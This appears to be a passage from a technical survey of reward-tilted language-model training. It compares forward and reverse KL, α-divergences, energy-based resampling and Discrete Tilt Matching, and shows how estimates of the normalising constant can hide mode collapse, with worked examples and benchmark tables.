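To generate text, Deng and colleagues draw n samples from the base model, give each the weight exp(−E), and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose the four texts A, B, C and D have energies of 0, −1, −1 and −2, the values that give the tilted target at β = 1, and four draws produce A, A, B and D. The weights of the draws are 1, 1, 2.718 and 7.389, so the procedure returns D with probability 61%, B with 22%, and A with 17%.

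The target probability of D is 29.6%. Averaged over all possible draws, the procedure returns D 15.4% of the time with n = 2, 25.6% with n = 10 and 29.2% with n = 100. Ferbach and colleagues use the same rule to model users choosing among images. It can make a text at most n times as likely as it is under the base model.

In their tests with human raters, Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per prompt using top-k sampling, which allows only the 10 most likely tokens at each step. With top-k sampling, drawing more samples brings the procedure closer to a tilt of the truncated base model, not the full one. The raters therefore judged a somewhat different distribution from the one whose likelihood the paper reports.

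### Bounding the likelihood

The log-probability of a text is log π0(x) − E(x) − log Z, so measuring likelihood requires an estimate of log Z. One estimate is Tₙ, the logarithm of the average weight over n base-model samples. It is too low on average, because a logarithm falls more for an underestimate than it rises for an equally large overestimate. Deng and colleagues pair it with a second estimate,

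(2n − 1) · Tₙ − 2(n − 1) · Tₙ₋₁.

If Tₙ is too low by c/n, the second estimate is too high by c/n, so the true value lies between them when n is large. For the four texts with n = 10, the two estimates average 0.889 and 0.942, and the true value, log Z, is 0.916.

The two estimates can fail to bracket the true value if the samples miss rare texts with very large weights. Both are then too low, which makes the model's likelihood look better than it is, and they can still agree closely. Deng and colleagues warn that their estimates might be biased even when the gap closes. At the last token of a continuation, they could compute the exact answer by trying every token, and it agreed well with the bounds, but this tests only a sum over a single token. Sequential Monte Carlo can give tighter bounds.

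### What improved

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The table gives test perplexities for models with a 24-layer base.

| Model | Parameters | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 203 million | 14.89 | 18.14 |
| Larger next-token model | 408 million | 13.92 | 18.24 |
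| Base model and left-to-right energy | 406 million | 13.81–13.82 | 17.46–17.48 |
| Base model and two-way energy | 406 million | 12.38–12.42 | – |
| Base model and two-way energy pretrained on extra text | 558 million | 12.10–12.16 | 15.17–15.22 |

On news text, the left-to-right energy function was hardly better than an ordinary model enlarged by the same number of parameters. Most of the gain came from using an energy function that processes the text in both directions.

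Lowering perplexity from 14.89 to 12.40 saves 0.183 nats per token, so over 40 tokens the forward KL from human text to the model falls by 7.3 nats. Resampling from n samples can raise a text's probability by at most a factor of n, so this gain requires at least e^7.3, or about 1,500, samples per continuation. The experiments used 10,000, which is above this minimum, but a few dozen would have been too few.

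Deng and colleagues also showed crowd workers pairs of continuations for 333 news prompts, mostly using a 12-layer base model. For 59% of the prompts, more workers preferred the best product model's continuation to the base model's. Neither the left-to-right energy nor the larger ordinary model gave a significant improvement, although the larger model's perplexity was almost two points lower than the base model's. Human continuations still beat those of the best 24-layer product model on 55% of prompts.

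Bakhtin and colleagues tested the samples with a separate classifier trained on text from other generators. It classified 17.8% of the base model's continuations as human, and 31.8% of the product's. Its overall accuracies imply that it classified about 97.6% of real human text as human. A model that matched human text perfectly would get the same score, so the product closed less than a fifth of the gap between the base model and human text.

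Lin, Jaech and colleagues independently had the same idea in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). In their pilot experiments, energy-based models without a base model did worse than comparable next-token models. Those that included a base model improved on it by a small but statistically significant amount on all three datasets.

### Text from other generators

An energy learned this way is a log ratio between a corpus and one particular base model, so it may not carry over to another generator, which makes different mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how well the classifiers transfer. The table shows the accuracy of a left-to-right classifier when the test generator had the same architecture as the training generator but a different random seed, and was trained on the test corpus. Guessing would give 50%.

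| Classifier's training corpus | Tested on books | Tested on news | Tested on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| News | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

When the classifier used the generator's own log-probability as its score, its accuracy was only 50.5% to 57.1%. The base model's probabilities contain almost no sign of the errors that a second network detects easily.

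Changing the generator's architecture lowered accuracy less than changing the corpus. On Wikipedia text, a classifier trained against a convolutional generator detected a small transformer's output with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for one trained against the same kind of transformer. In the hardest test, which used GPT-2 text on a new corpus, a larger two-way classifier trained on all three corpora reached 79.2% on the largest GPT-2 model with top-k sampling and 61.3% with unrestricted sampling.

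Poor transfer does little harm to the residual model itself, because the energy is only used with the base model it was trained against. It matters if a developer uses the energy as a reward for further training, because the model then changes and the classifier has to score text from a generator it never trained on.

### Markov chains and trained proposals

A Markov chain sampler starts with some text and changes it repeatedly, following rules that make the chain visit each text in proportion to its target probability. The changes depend only on ratios of target probabilities, so Z cancels. Gibbs sampling redraws one token at a time given all the others. With 50,096 possible tokens, one pass over a 40-token continuation takes about 2 million runs of the energy network. Deng and colleagues rejected Gibbs sampling as too slow. They also ruled out chains that follow the gradient of the energy,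 because text is discrete and can't change by small amounts.

Independent Metropolis–Hastings proposes a whole new text from the language model and moves to it with probability min(1, w_new/w_old), where w is the weight exp(−E). If the chain is at D, it accepts a proposal of A 13.5% of the time and of B or C 36.8% of the time, so it stays at D for about four proposals on average. In general, the average stay at a text is at least w/Z proposals. The gain of 7.3 nats makes w/Z typically around 1,500 for human news text, so the chain would barely move.

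Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, found that this chain converged very slowly with hard filters. They combine training with rejection instead. A developer first trains a model a towards the filtered target g, then draws from a until a text passes the filter. If a′ is the distribution of the texts that pass, they prove that

KL(g||a) = KL(g||a′) − log(acceptance rate of a).

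Training a to be closer to g therefore limits both the remaining error and the number of draws. In the GPT-2 experiment with "amazing", 56% of the trained model's samples contained the word. Discarding the others would take an average of 1.8 draws per text kept and remove 0.58 nats of divergence. Any distortion among the texts that contain the word would remain.

### Targets that no efficient next-token model can match

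Kim and colleagues need the filter partly because training alone can't always reach the target, even in principle. To match the target, a next-token model would have to sum over possible endings at every step, and this sum is large even for simple conditions. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text ending in "love", whose probability is a sum over a number of texts that grows exponentially with length.

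Lin and colleagues turned this into a proof. Their target contains texts made of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A program can easily score a text by substituting the values and checking the formula. Suppose a next-token model has written the formula "a and (not a or b)". The only valid ending is 11, so the model must put all its probability on 1 as the next token. To do that, it must rule out every solution that starts with 0. For long formulas, this amounts to solving the satisfiability problem, for which no efficient method is known.

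The proof covers models with any parameters, including ones that no training run could find, as long as the number of parameters and the running time grow only polynomially with text length. It assumes that hard search problems stay hard even for programs with stored hints of polynomial size, which most computer scientists believe. If so, no such model can give positive probability to all the valid texts and no others. Nor can it approximate the next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, and for some targets this limit on approximation holds even when every text has positive probability.

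Kim and colleagues adapted the argument to filtered language models. Assuming only that P ≠ NP, they prove that for some ordinary next-token model and some easily computed filter, no efficient next-token model matches the filtered distribution. This result concerns whether an efficient matching network exists, while Pachet and Roy's concerned the difficulty of computing Z.

These are worst-case results. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most easily checked sets of texts are affected, and the proofs don't show that a toxicity filter is a hard case. They do rule out a general guarantee that enough fine-tuning will reach the tilted target.

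Lin and colleagues show that next-token models can cover more targets if they write hidden text first. For example, a sampler can pick truth values in the hidden text and then write a formula they satisfy, so it never has to search for a solution. But computing the probability of the visible text then requires summing over every hidden draft that could have led to it. An energy-based model has the opposite trade-off, since its unnormalised scores take little compute but its samples take a lot.

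Current reasoning models write long working before their answers, and *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that such intermediate steps extend what transformers can express. For these models, a KL penalty on the working and answer together is an upper bound on the KL of the answers alone, which cannot be computed directly. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) tries a more limited form of planning inside the next-token predictor, and its model outperformed ordinary transformers with more parameters on several tasks.

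### Reaching the target in small tilts

Some recent methods write the target as a product and train a network to sample from it in stages. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, 2025) developed this approach for continuous data such as images. As in the repeated tilts described earlier, the method strengthens the tilt gradually to avoid noisy weights. As 1/β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. For the four texts, the variance of the reward under the base model is 0.41, so raising 1/β from 0 to 0.1 should raise the mean reward by about 0.041, close to the exact increase of 0.0415. The paper applies this rule to the velocities that guide an image model from noise to a picture.

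Discrete Tilt Matching, the method of Chen and colleagues, brings the idea to masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order. Computing the probability of a finished text would mean adding up every order in which the model could have filled it in. Standard reinforcement learning needs that probability and has to approximate it. Discrete Tilt Matching doesn't need it. Each stage has four steps:

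1. Sample complete texts from the current model.
2. Give each text the weight exp(h · r(x)), where h is the size of the step in 1/β.
3. Blank out some of its tokens at random.
4. Train the model to restore them, with each text's loss multiplied by its weight.

For example, suppose a half-blank text can only become B or D, and the base model fills it in as B 75% of the time. Weighting B by 2.718 and D by 7.389 raises D's share from 25% to 47.5%, its share in the tilted target. This works because the blanking procedure does not depend on a text's reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a network that minimises the loss has exactly the tilted distribution, and that the excess loss divided by the average weight is an upper bound on the forward KL.

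They also reduce the noise by mixing in the current model's predictions as training targets. With h · r = 0.1, the model's predictions get a weight of 1 and the sampled token gets 0.105, so each text makes only a small correction, and a text with zero reward makes none.

The table gives their accuracies for an 8-billion-parameter model generating up to 256 tokens, along with those of the strongest competing method, a reinforcement learning method called SPG.

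| Benchmark | Base model | SPG | Discrete Tilt Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 27.7% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 16.8% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 32.4% | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.2% | 86.1% | 81.6% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in individual blanks well doesn't carry over fully to long chains of reasoning.

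The size of the steps also affected diversity. In a test on paths through a maze, the model produced a few nearly identical paths when the steps were large or the noise reduction was left out. On Countdown, the best of four step sizes was h = 6, which multiplies a text's odds by about 400 per point of reward. Smaller steps did worse with the same amount of computation, because each stage ended before the model had fitted its target and the errors added up. The base model solved only 1.95% of Countdown puzzles that need multiplication or division. Discrete Tilt Matching raised this to 2.78%, while SPG's accuracy on them fell to zero. The difference is small, and accuracy doesn't measure how close the model came to the tilted distribution.

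## Forward and reverse KL, and the diversity each one loses

Two developers who start with the same base model, reward and temperature can end up with different models if one minimises the forward KL to the tilted target and the other minimises the reverse KL. Suppose the target gives the texts "aa" and "bb" a probability of one half each. The model can adjust the probability of each letter in each position, but it has to choose the two letters independently.

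Forward KL is infinite if the model never writes "aa" or never writes "bb". It is lowest when the model chooses each letter with probability one half. That model writes all four texts equally often, so it covers the whole target, but half of its output is wrong. Reverse KL is infinite if the model has any chance of writing "ab" or "ba". A model that chooses letters independently can rule out both only by always writing "aa" or always writing "bb". Its output is then always acceptable, but it misses half of the target.

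| Model | aa | bb | ab | ba | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest forward KL | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.69 | infinite |
| Lowest reverse KL | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

Each model's KL divergence from the target is log 2, or 0.69 nats, in its own direction and infinite in the other. Researchers call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region where the target has high probability.

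If the second letter could depend on the first, a model could match the target exactly, and both divergences would be zero. The two methods therefore differ only because real models are limited in which distributions they can represent, their training samples are noisy, or training stops before the optimum.

A language model gives every text nonzero probability, so its reverse KL to this target is infinite. With a finite temperature, the reverse KL is finite and the solution depends on β. Suppose the base model writes all four texts equally often, and the reward is 1 for "aa" and "bb" and 0 for the other two.

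| β | Target: "aa" and "bb", each | Lowest reverse KL: "aa" | Lowest reverse KL: "bb" | Lowest reverse KL: wrong texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 46.2% | 73.1% | 2.1% | 24.8% |
| 0.25 | 49.1% | 95.8% | 0.05% | 4.2% |

At β = 0.5 or above, the best independent model is the same under reverse KL as under forward KL. Below 0.5, the best model under reverse KL favours either "aa" or "bb", although the target makes them equally likely. At β = 0.4, one best model writes "aa" about 35 times as often as "bb", and another favours "bb" by the same amount. The best model under forward KL gives every text a probability of 25% at any β.

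### Training with other divergences

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go et al.) gives one training rule that covers both KL divergences and many other f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(t) over texts from the target, where t is the model's probability for a text divided by the target's, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL.

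The gradient of any f-divergence between the model π and the target distribution π* is an average over texts sampled from the model. Each update is a policy gradient step in which a text x has the pseudo-reward −f′(π(x)/π*(x)), where f′ is the derivative of the function f that defines the divergence. Forward KL gives the distributional policy gradient, and reverse KL gives reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

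They compared the two KLs with two symmetric divergences. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the target's probabilities. Jensen–Shannon, as they define it, adds the KL divergences of the model and the target from an equal mixture of the two. The table gives the pseudo-rewards, shifted so that a perfect match would score zero, for five ratios of target to model probability.

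| Divergence | Ratio 0 | Ratio 1/100 | Ratio 1/2 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −1 | −0.99 | −0.5 | 1 | 99 |
| Reverse KL | −∞ | −4.6 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| Total variation | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.29 | 0.41 | 3.9 |

Under forward KL, a text that the model writes far too rarely gets a huge positive score, while one it should never write gets only −1. Under reverse KL, scores can be arbitrarily negative, so training quickly removes texts with a very low target probability. All four rules learn only from texts that the model samples, so even forward KL can't bring back a text that the model has stopped producing.

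The experiments covered thirteen tasks, mostly with the smallest GPT-2. In one, the target favoured positive sentiment, with β = 0.1. Training with reverse KL gave the most positive texts, but they had low entropy. It also gave by far the lowest reverse KL but did not lower the other three divergences. Training with any of those three lowered all four.

Forward KL had a different problem on four tasks that each required a particular word. The rarest was "Wikileaks", which appears in about 8 of every million GPT-2 texts. Training with forward KL gave worse results than training with the other divergences, even when Go and colleagues measured the results by forward KL. They suspect that noise was the cause. At the start of training, the ratio is one over the acceptance rate, or about 125,000, for a text containing "Wikileaks" and zero for every other text. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward for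 a text containing the word is only about 11. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse than the other divergences.

Total variation's pseudo-reward jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 when the ratio passes 1, so updates become noisy when the model is already close to the target. Jensen–Shannon balanced alignment and diversity well in all the experiments, and Go and colleagues suggest it as a default. The ranking of the methods stayed the same as model size increased from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

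Another test by Go and colleagues is relevant to the two-letter example. Their target was a pretrained model with the same architecture as the model being trained, so the trained model could represent it. Under reverse KL, the model still lost a lot of entropy at first, but it then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. Forward KL training was again noisy and slow. This suggests that the lasting loss of entropy under reverse KL comes largely from limits on what the model can represent, while forward KL training is noisy whether or not the model can represent the target.

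### Keeping the correct answers in proportion

A verifier's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kruszewski and colleagues aim for the hard filter, which keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. The tilted target approaches this filter as β goes to zero, and they prove that the total variation distance between the two is the share of wrong answers left in the tilted target. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, that share is 77% at β = 1, 55% at β = 0.5 and 0.04% at β = 0.1.

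The same β therefore produces different shares of correct answers on different problems. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that a target with 90% correct answers needs β = 0.23 if the base model solves the problem 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it solves it half the time. He suggests choosing the desired share of correct answers and calculating β from it.

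The reverse KL to the filtered target is infinite, as it was in the two-letter example. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1 and stay finite in between:

D(π, π*) = (1 − Σ π(x)^α · π*(x)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)), summed over all texts x.

In the two-letter example, the best independent model writes all four texts equally often when α is below 0.5 and only one text when α is above 0.5. At 0.5 the two solutions tie. Larger models have many more intermediate options, so their behaviour can change more gradually with α.

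Kruszewski and colleagues also split the divergence into two parts. One depends only on how often the model is wrong, and the other on whether its correct answers have the right proportions. As α approaches 1, only the part for wrong answers grows without limit.

Suppose the target has two equally likely correct answers. One model gives both equally often but is wrong 1% of the time, and another always gives the same correct answer. At α = 0.5, the divergence is 0.02 for the varied model and 1.17 for the repetitive one. At α = 0.99, it is 1.00 for the varied model and 0.70 for the repetitive one, so a 1% error rate is penalized more than never giving one of the two correct answers.

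Their training method, α-DPG, gives each sampled answer x the pseudo-reward

min((π*(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1, 10),

and subtracts the average for the other answers to the same problem. The cap of 10 limits the noise from rare answers, and without it training is unstable at low values of α, such as 0.5 or less. At α = 0 the cap applies once the target probability is more than 11 times the model's, and at α = 0.5 once it is more than 121 times. Answers beyond the cap all get the same push, so the capped method no longer minimises the α-divergence exactly. The normaliser Z comes from only four sampled answers per problem. Replacing it with an estimate from 128 base-model samples gave no clear improvement.

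When α is just below 1, the power 1 − α is almost zero, so (π*/π)^(1−α) is about 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. The update is then REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with correctness as the reward. At α = 0, the other end of the range, the rule is the distributional policy gradient, which becomes rejection-sampling fine-tuning if all the answers are sampled from the base model.

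### One proof attempt and 256 attempts

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Coverage matters here because a user can generate hundreds of attempts, and the checker will find any that work. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 23%, but the model's average precision hardly changes.

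The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs. The researchers trained it further on about 10,000 solvable problems and kept 200 others for testing. Their main baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which they ran both without a KL penalty, as some recent work recommends, and with a penalty of β = 0.1. Other baselines were GPG and ReMax (two more policy gradient methods without a KL penalty), a version of GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs, and a method that trains directly for success within several attempts.

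| Method | Correct in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 162 |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 169 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 172 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 |
| Training for several attempts | 55.9% | 87.5% | 175 |
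| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 176 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 163 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 |

GRPO without a penalty raised the success rate with one attempt per problem by almost 15 percentage points, but the base model did better with sixteen attempts. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy for the GRPO model, but it could no longer solve some hard ones. On one problem, it produced the same proof in all 16 attempts. The entropy of the lemmas and theorems used in the proofs was 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 for α-DPG at α = 0.25, and 2.60 for GRPO.

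The trade-off is clear at the extremes. The α = 0.25 model solved 177 problems, well ahead of GRPO's 162. Finer comparisons are less certain, because one problem is half a percentage point. The best α-DPG model solved only four more problems than the base model. The α = 0.97 model solved nine fewer problems than the α = 0.96 model, although their precision was nearly the same, so chance must explain part of the differences between neighbouring rows.

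Even with α = 0, the model was wrong in 38% of attempts, while the filtered target is never wrong. The models in the table are therefore better seen as still approaching the target than as the best approximation for each α. Kruszewski and colleagues also note that they tested only one task and one base model.

### Why accuracy outweighs variety

Dymetman explains the collapse under small β by comparing two models. Under the KL-penalised objective, one model scores higher than another if its accuracy advantage exceeds β times its extra KL from the base model. At β = 0.001, which two of the Lean baselines used, one percentage point of accuracy makes up for 10 nats of KL. That is more than the 9.2 nats of KL produced by filtering the base model's texts to keep one in 10,000.

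A perfectly flexible model would still come close to the filtered target. For a limited model, repeating one correct answer is much easier than giving all the correct answers in the right proportions, because it only has to learn one token at each position instead of the right probabilities wherever two correct answers diverge.

To test this, Dymetman used texts of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a text is correct if its first and last tokens agree. The model being trained chose its last token based only on the middle one, so it couldn't take the first into account. With only 27 possible texts, he could calculate every gradient exactly. The base model was correct about 35% of the time.

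At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the texts 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the filtered target gives about half its probability to the six correct texts whose tokens are not all equal. At very small β, the trained model's forward KL from the filtered target reached 6.3 nats, while another model of the same kind came within 1.0 nats of the target. But that model was correct only 39% of the time, so minimising forward KL would hardly have improved on the base model.

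The limits on what a model can represent are only part of the cause. When Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier tokens, the model could match the filtered target, but exact gradient training at small β still collapsed. He attributes the collapse to the steep gain from accuracy early in training.

Gradient training can favour common answers even when there are no limits on the model and no sampling noise. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong one with 0.7. The model has one adjustable score per answer and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in tiny steps, both correct answers gain, but the more common one gains faster because the update to each score is proportional to the answer's current probability. When the model reaches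 99% accuracy, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.925 and 0.065. The odds between them have gone from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, although both earn the same reward. A KL penalty would pull the odds back towards 2 to 1, but more weakly the smaller β is.

### Forward KL for diffusion models

Forward KL can also train masked diffusion language models. In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) train on answers from a recent copy of the model, using importance weights to correct for the difference between that copy and the tilted target. As in Discrete Tilt Matching, the model learns to restore masked tokens, and each answer's weight multiplies its loss.

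All the weights are positive, so training makes every sampled answer more likely, even if all of them are bad. With only a few samples per problem, good answers that the sample missed can lose probability as a result. The researchers therefore subtract a baseline from the weights. In the simplest version, the weights average 1 and the baseline is 1, so a set of equally good answers produces no update. On Sudoku with a small batch, the model didn't improve without a baseline, while all three baselines they tried raised the reward.

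The baseline does not change the average update only while the model is identical to the copy that wrote the answers. Zhu and colleagues reuse each batch for up to 24 updates, which saves a lot of sampling, but after the first update the method no longer follows the forward KL exactly. Training was still stable. With a faster sampler, the method reached the same reward on Countdown as an earlier reinforcement learning method, using 31% of the compute.

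The table gives accuracies for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, when it generates 256 tokens. The middle column gives the best result among the earlier reinforcement learning methods compared.

| Benchmark | Base model | Best earlier method | Distribution Matching Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.8% | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 35.0% | 38.0% | 38.2% |
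| Countdown | 14.5% | 67.2% | 80.9% |
| Sudoku | 6.1% | 24.2% | 63.8% |

The gains on the two puzzles are large, but on MATH500 the difference from the best earlier method is one problem out of 500. The method also depended on its starting point, since a version of LLaDA first trained on 1,000 worked reasoning examples reached only 25.7% on Sudoku. These results show that forward KL can be a practical training objective at this scale, but they measure accuracy on one answer per problem, not how much of the base model's variety survived.

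*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses the same abbreviation, DMPO, for a different method, which extends GRPO for ordinary language models. It also attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL. However, it treats forward KL as impractical, whereas Zhu and colleagues make it work with importance weights, though this introduces the small-batch problem.

### Findings that reverse KL does not explain

The Lean results are weaker evidence against reverse KL than they first appear. The GRPO model that lost the most coverage had no KL penalty, so it was not minimising reverse KL to any tilted target. With a penalty of β = 0.1, GRPO solved 174 problems within 256 attempts, one more than the base model. α-DPG at α = 0 did slightly better than GRPO with the penalty, solving two more problems and scoring 1.1 percentage points higher on precision. On this evidence, most of the lost coverage came from leaving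 out the penalty, and changing the divergence added a small gain.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about planning tasks. Without a KL penalty, the model's output became steadily less varied during training. Adding the penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training problems. The paper argues that this explains why studies disagree about the penalty. Staying close to a capable base model helps the trained model generalise, but when the base model is weak, the penalty stops the trained model from learning enough.

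*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) supports the reverse-KL explanation more strongly because it compares penalties directly. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty, or with no penalty, became worse at solving a problem within several attempts. Outside the training domain, the reverse KL models could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties improved results for both single and multiple attempts.

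However, the forward KL term in that study appears to measure the distance from the original model, because the paper describes it as making the model rehearse what it already knew. If so, the objective is the average reward minus β · KL(π0||π), and its optimum is not the exponential tilt. Setting the derivative to zero gives π(x) = β · π0(x)/(c − r(x)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add to one. With a yes-or-no reward, this optimum still keeps correct answers in their base proportions. The study therefore compares two ways of staying near the base model that differ in their target distributions as well as their divergences.

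Forward KL can also make training collapse. *CRISP* (2026) trains a model to reason more briefly by learning from its own outputs, with no reward from a verifier. With reverse KL, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B scored 95.7% on MATH-500 and 75.0% on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With forward KL, the scores fell to 5.7% and 0.4%, mostly within the first 100 training steps, and the answers grew to the 30,000-token limit or close to it. Jensen–Shannon training was stable, though it shortened the answers slightly less than reverse KL did. The setting is different from reinforcement learning, but the result shows that covering more of a target doesn't help if the model can't produce usable text during training.

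Kruszewski and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether diversity depends on the path training takes or only on the optimum it approaches. A developer would start training at a low α, which encourages coverage, and gradually raise it towards 1. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would affect diversity. If both models were equally varied, the lost diversity would more likely come from limits on what the model can represent.

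## Measuring how close a trained model is to its target

A developer has to know how far a model is from the target before working out whether it falls short because of its training or its own limits. With the base model π0, the trained model πθ and the reward r, the developer can compute πθ(x) and P(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) for any text x. The target probability is P(x)/Z, where only Z is unknown.

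Both KL divergences depend on the log weight of a text, log(P(x)/πθ(x)). If the model matches the target exactly, every text has the same log weight, log Z. Otherwise the log weights vary, and

reverse KL = log Z − the average log weight over texts from the trained model,

forward KL = the average log weight over texts from the target − log Z.

Estimating the reverse KL requires Z and samples from the trained model. The forward KL also requires Z, but its samples must come from the target, and developers train a model because the target is hard to sample from directly.

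### Estimating Z and the two divergences

The simplest estimate of Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over samples from the base model, which for a hard filter is the fraction of samples accepted. The estimate is less accurate when the texts that contribute most to the average are rarer. If the acceptance rate is 1 in 10,000, a million samples contain about 100 acceptable texts, so the estimate of Z is typically off by about 10%, and log Z by about 0.1 nats.

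Any other model q that can produce all the target's texts also works for estimating Z, because Z is the average of P(x)/q(x) over samples from q. When q is the trained model, this average is the baseline that Korbak and colleagues subtract in the distributional policy gradient.

For the forward KL, Khalifa and colleagues replace the missing target samples with importance weights:

forward KL = −log Z + (1/Z) · the average over q of (P(x)/q(x)) · log(P(x)/πθ(x)).

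A running average over all the samples drawn during training estimates Z, the target's normalizing constant. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate, and the estimates become more precise as the proposal q approaches the target.

The table applies these formulas to two models of the four example texts at β = 1. The mild model has moved part of the way from the base model to the target, and the collapsed model writes D 97% of the time.

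| | Target | Mild model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.160 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Probability of B | 0.326 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C | 0.218 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Probability of D | 0.296 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Log weights of A, B, C, D | all 0.916 | 0.47, 1.00, 1.00, 1.08 | 3.69, 4.40, 4.00, −0.27 |
| Average log weight over the model's texts | 0.916 | 0.888 | −0.143 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.027 | 1.059 |
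| Forward KL | 0 | 0.024 | 1.901 |

### What a small sample hides

These values are exact because they use all four texts. Suppose instead that a developer draws ten texts from the collapsed model and estimates the values from them. There is a 74% chance that all ten are D. In that case, each has P(x)/πθ(x) = 0.762, so the estimate of Z is 0.762, every log weight equals log 0.762, and both KL divergences are estimated as exactly zero, even though this is the worse of the two models.

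The estimate of Z is still correct on average, because the other 3% of draws have weights between 40 and 82. But a language model that has dropped a text may produce it once in a billion samples, and then nobody will see the large weight. If the same n samples from the trained model supply both Z and the weighted average, the estimated forward KL cannot exceed log n, however far the model is from the target. This limit is 2.3 nats for ten samples and 13.8 for a million.

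Samples from a second source help detect a collapsed model. Ten draws from the base model in exact proportion give an estimate of 2.498 for Z, while the collapsed model's own samples give 0.762. Comparing the two estimates shows that the collapsed model's samples cover only about 30% of the target. Khalifa and colleagues get some of this protection automatically because they use samples from the proposal, an earlier version of the model, to evaluate the model being trained. If the new model stops producing a text that the proposal still produces, that text's log weight rises, and so does the estimated forward KL.

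Base-model samples can also miss texts, as the first section showed with ten draws that contain no D. If the draws are five A's, three B's and two C's, the estimate of Z is 1.859 instead of 2.498, and the mild model's reverse KL comes out as −0.268. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the developer can tell that something is wrong. For the collapsed model, the same estimate of Z gives 0.763, which is too low but looks plausible.

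### Bounds on log Z

Zhao and colleagues bound the unknown log Z from below and above. Both bounds use sequential Monte Carlo with a learned "twist function" that estimates the value of each unfinished draft (its average multiplier over possible endings).

At each step, every draft gets a weight that depends on how much its estimated value has changed. The product of each step's average weight is an estimate of Z. This estimate is unbiased even if the twist function is poor, because the last step uses the true reward. But its logarithm is too low on average, for the reason given in the section on energy-based models, so averaging the logarithm over many runs gives a lower bound on log Z.

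The upper bound needs one exact sample from the target in each run. The sampler includes this text among its drafts and always keeps at least one copy of it, while the other drafts develop as usual. Across runs, the exact samples include texts that the sampler tends to miss, so the average logarithm is now too high.

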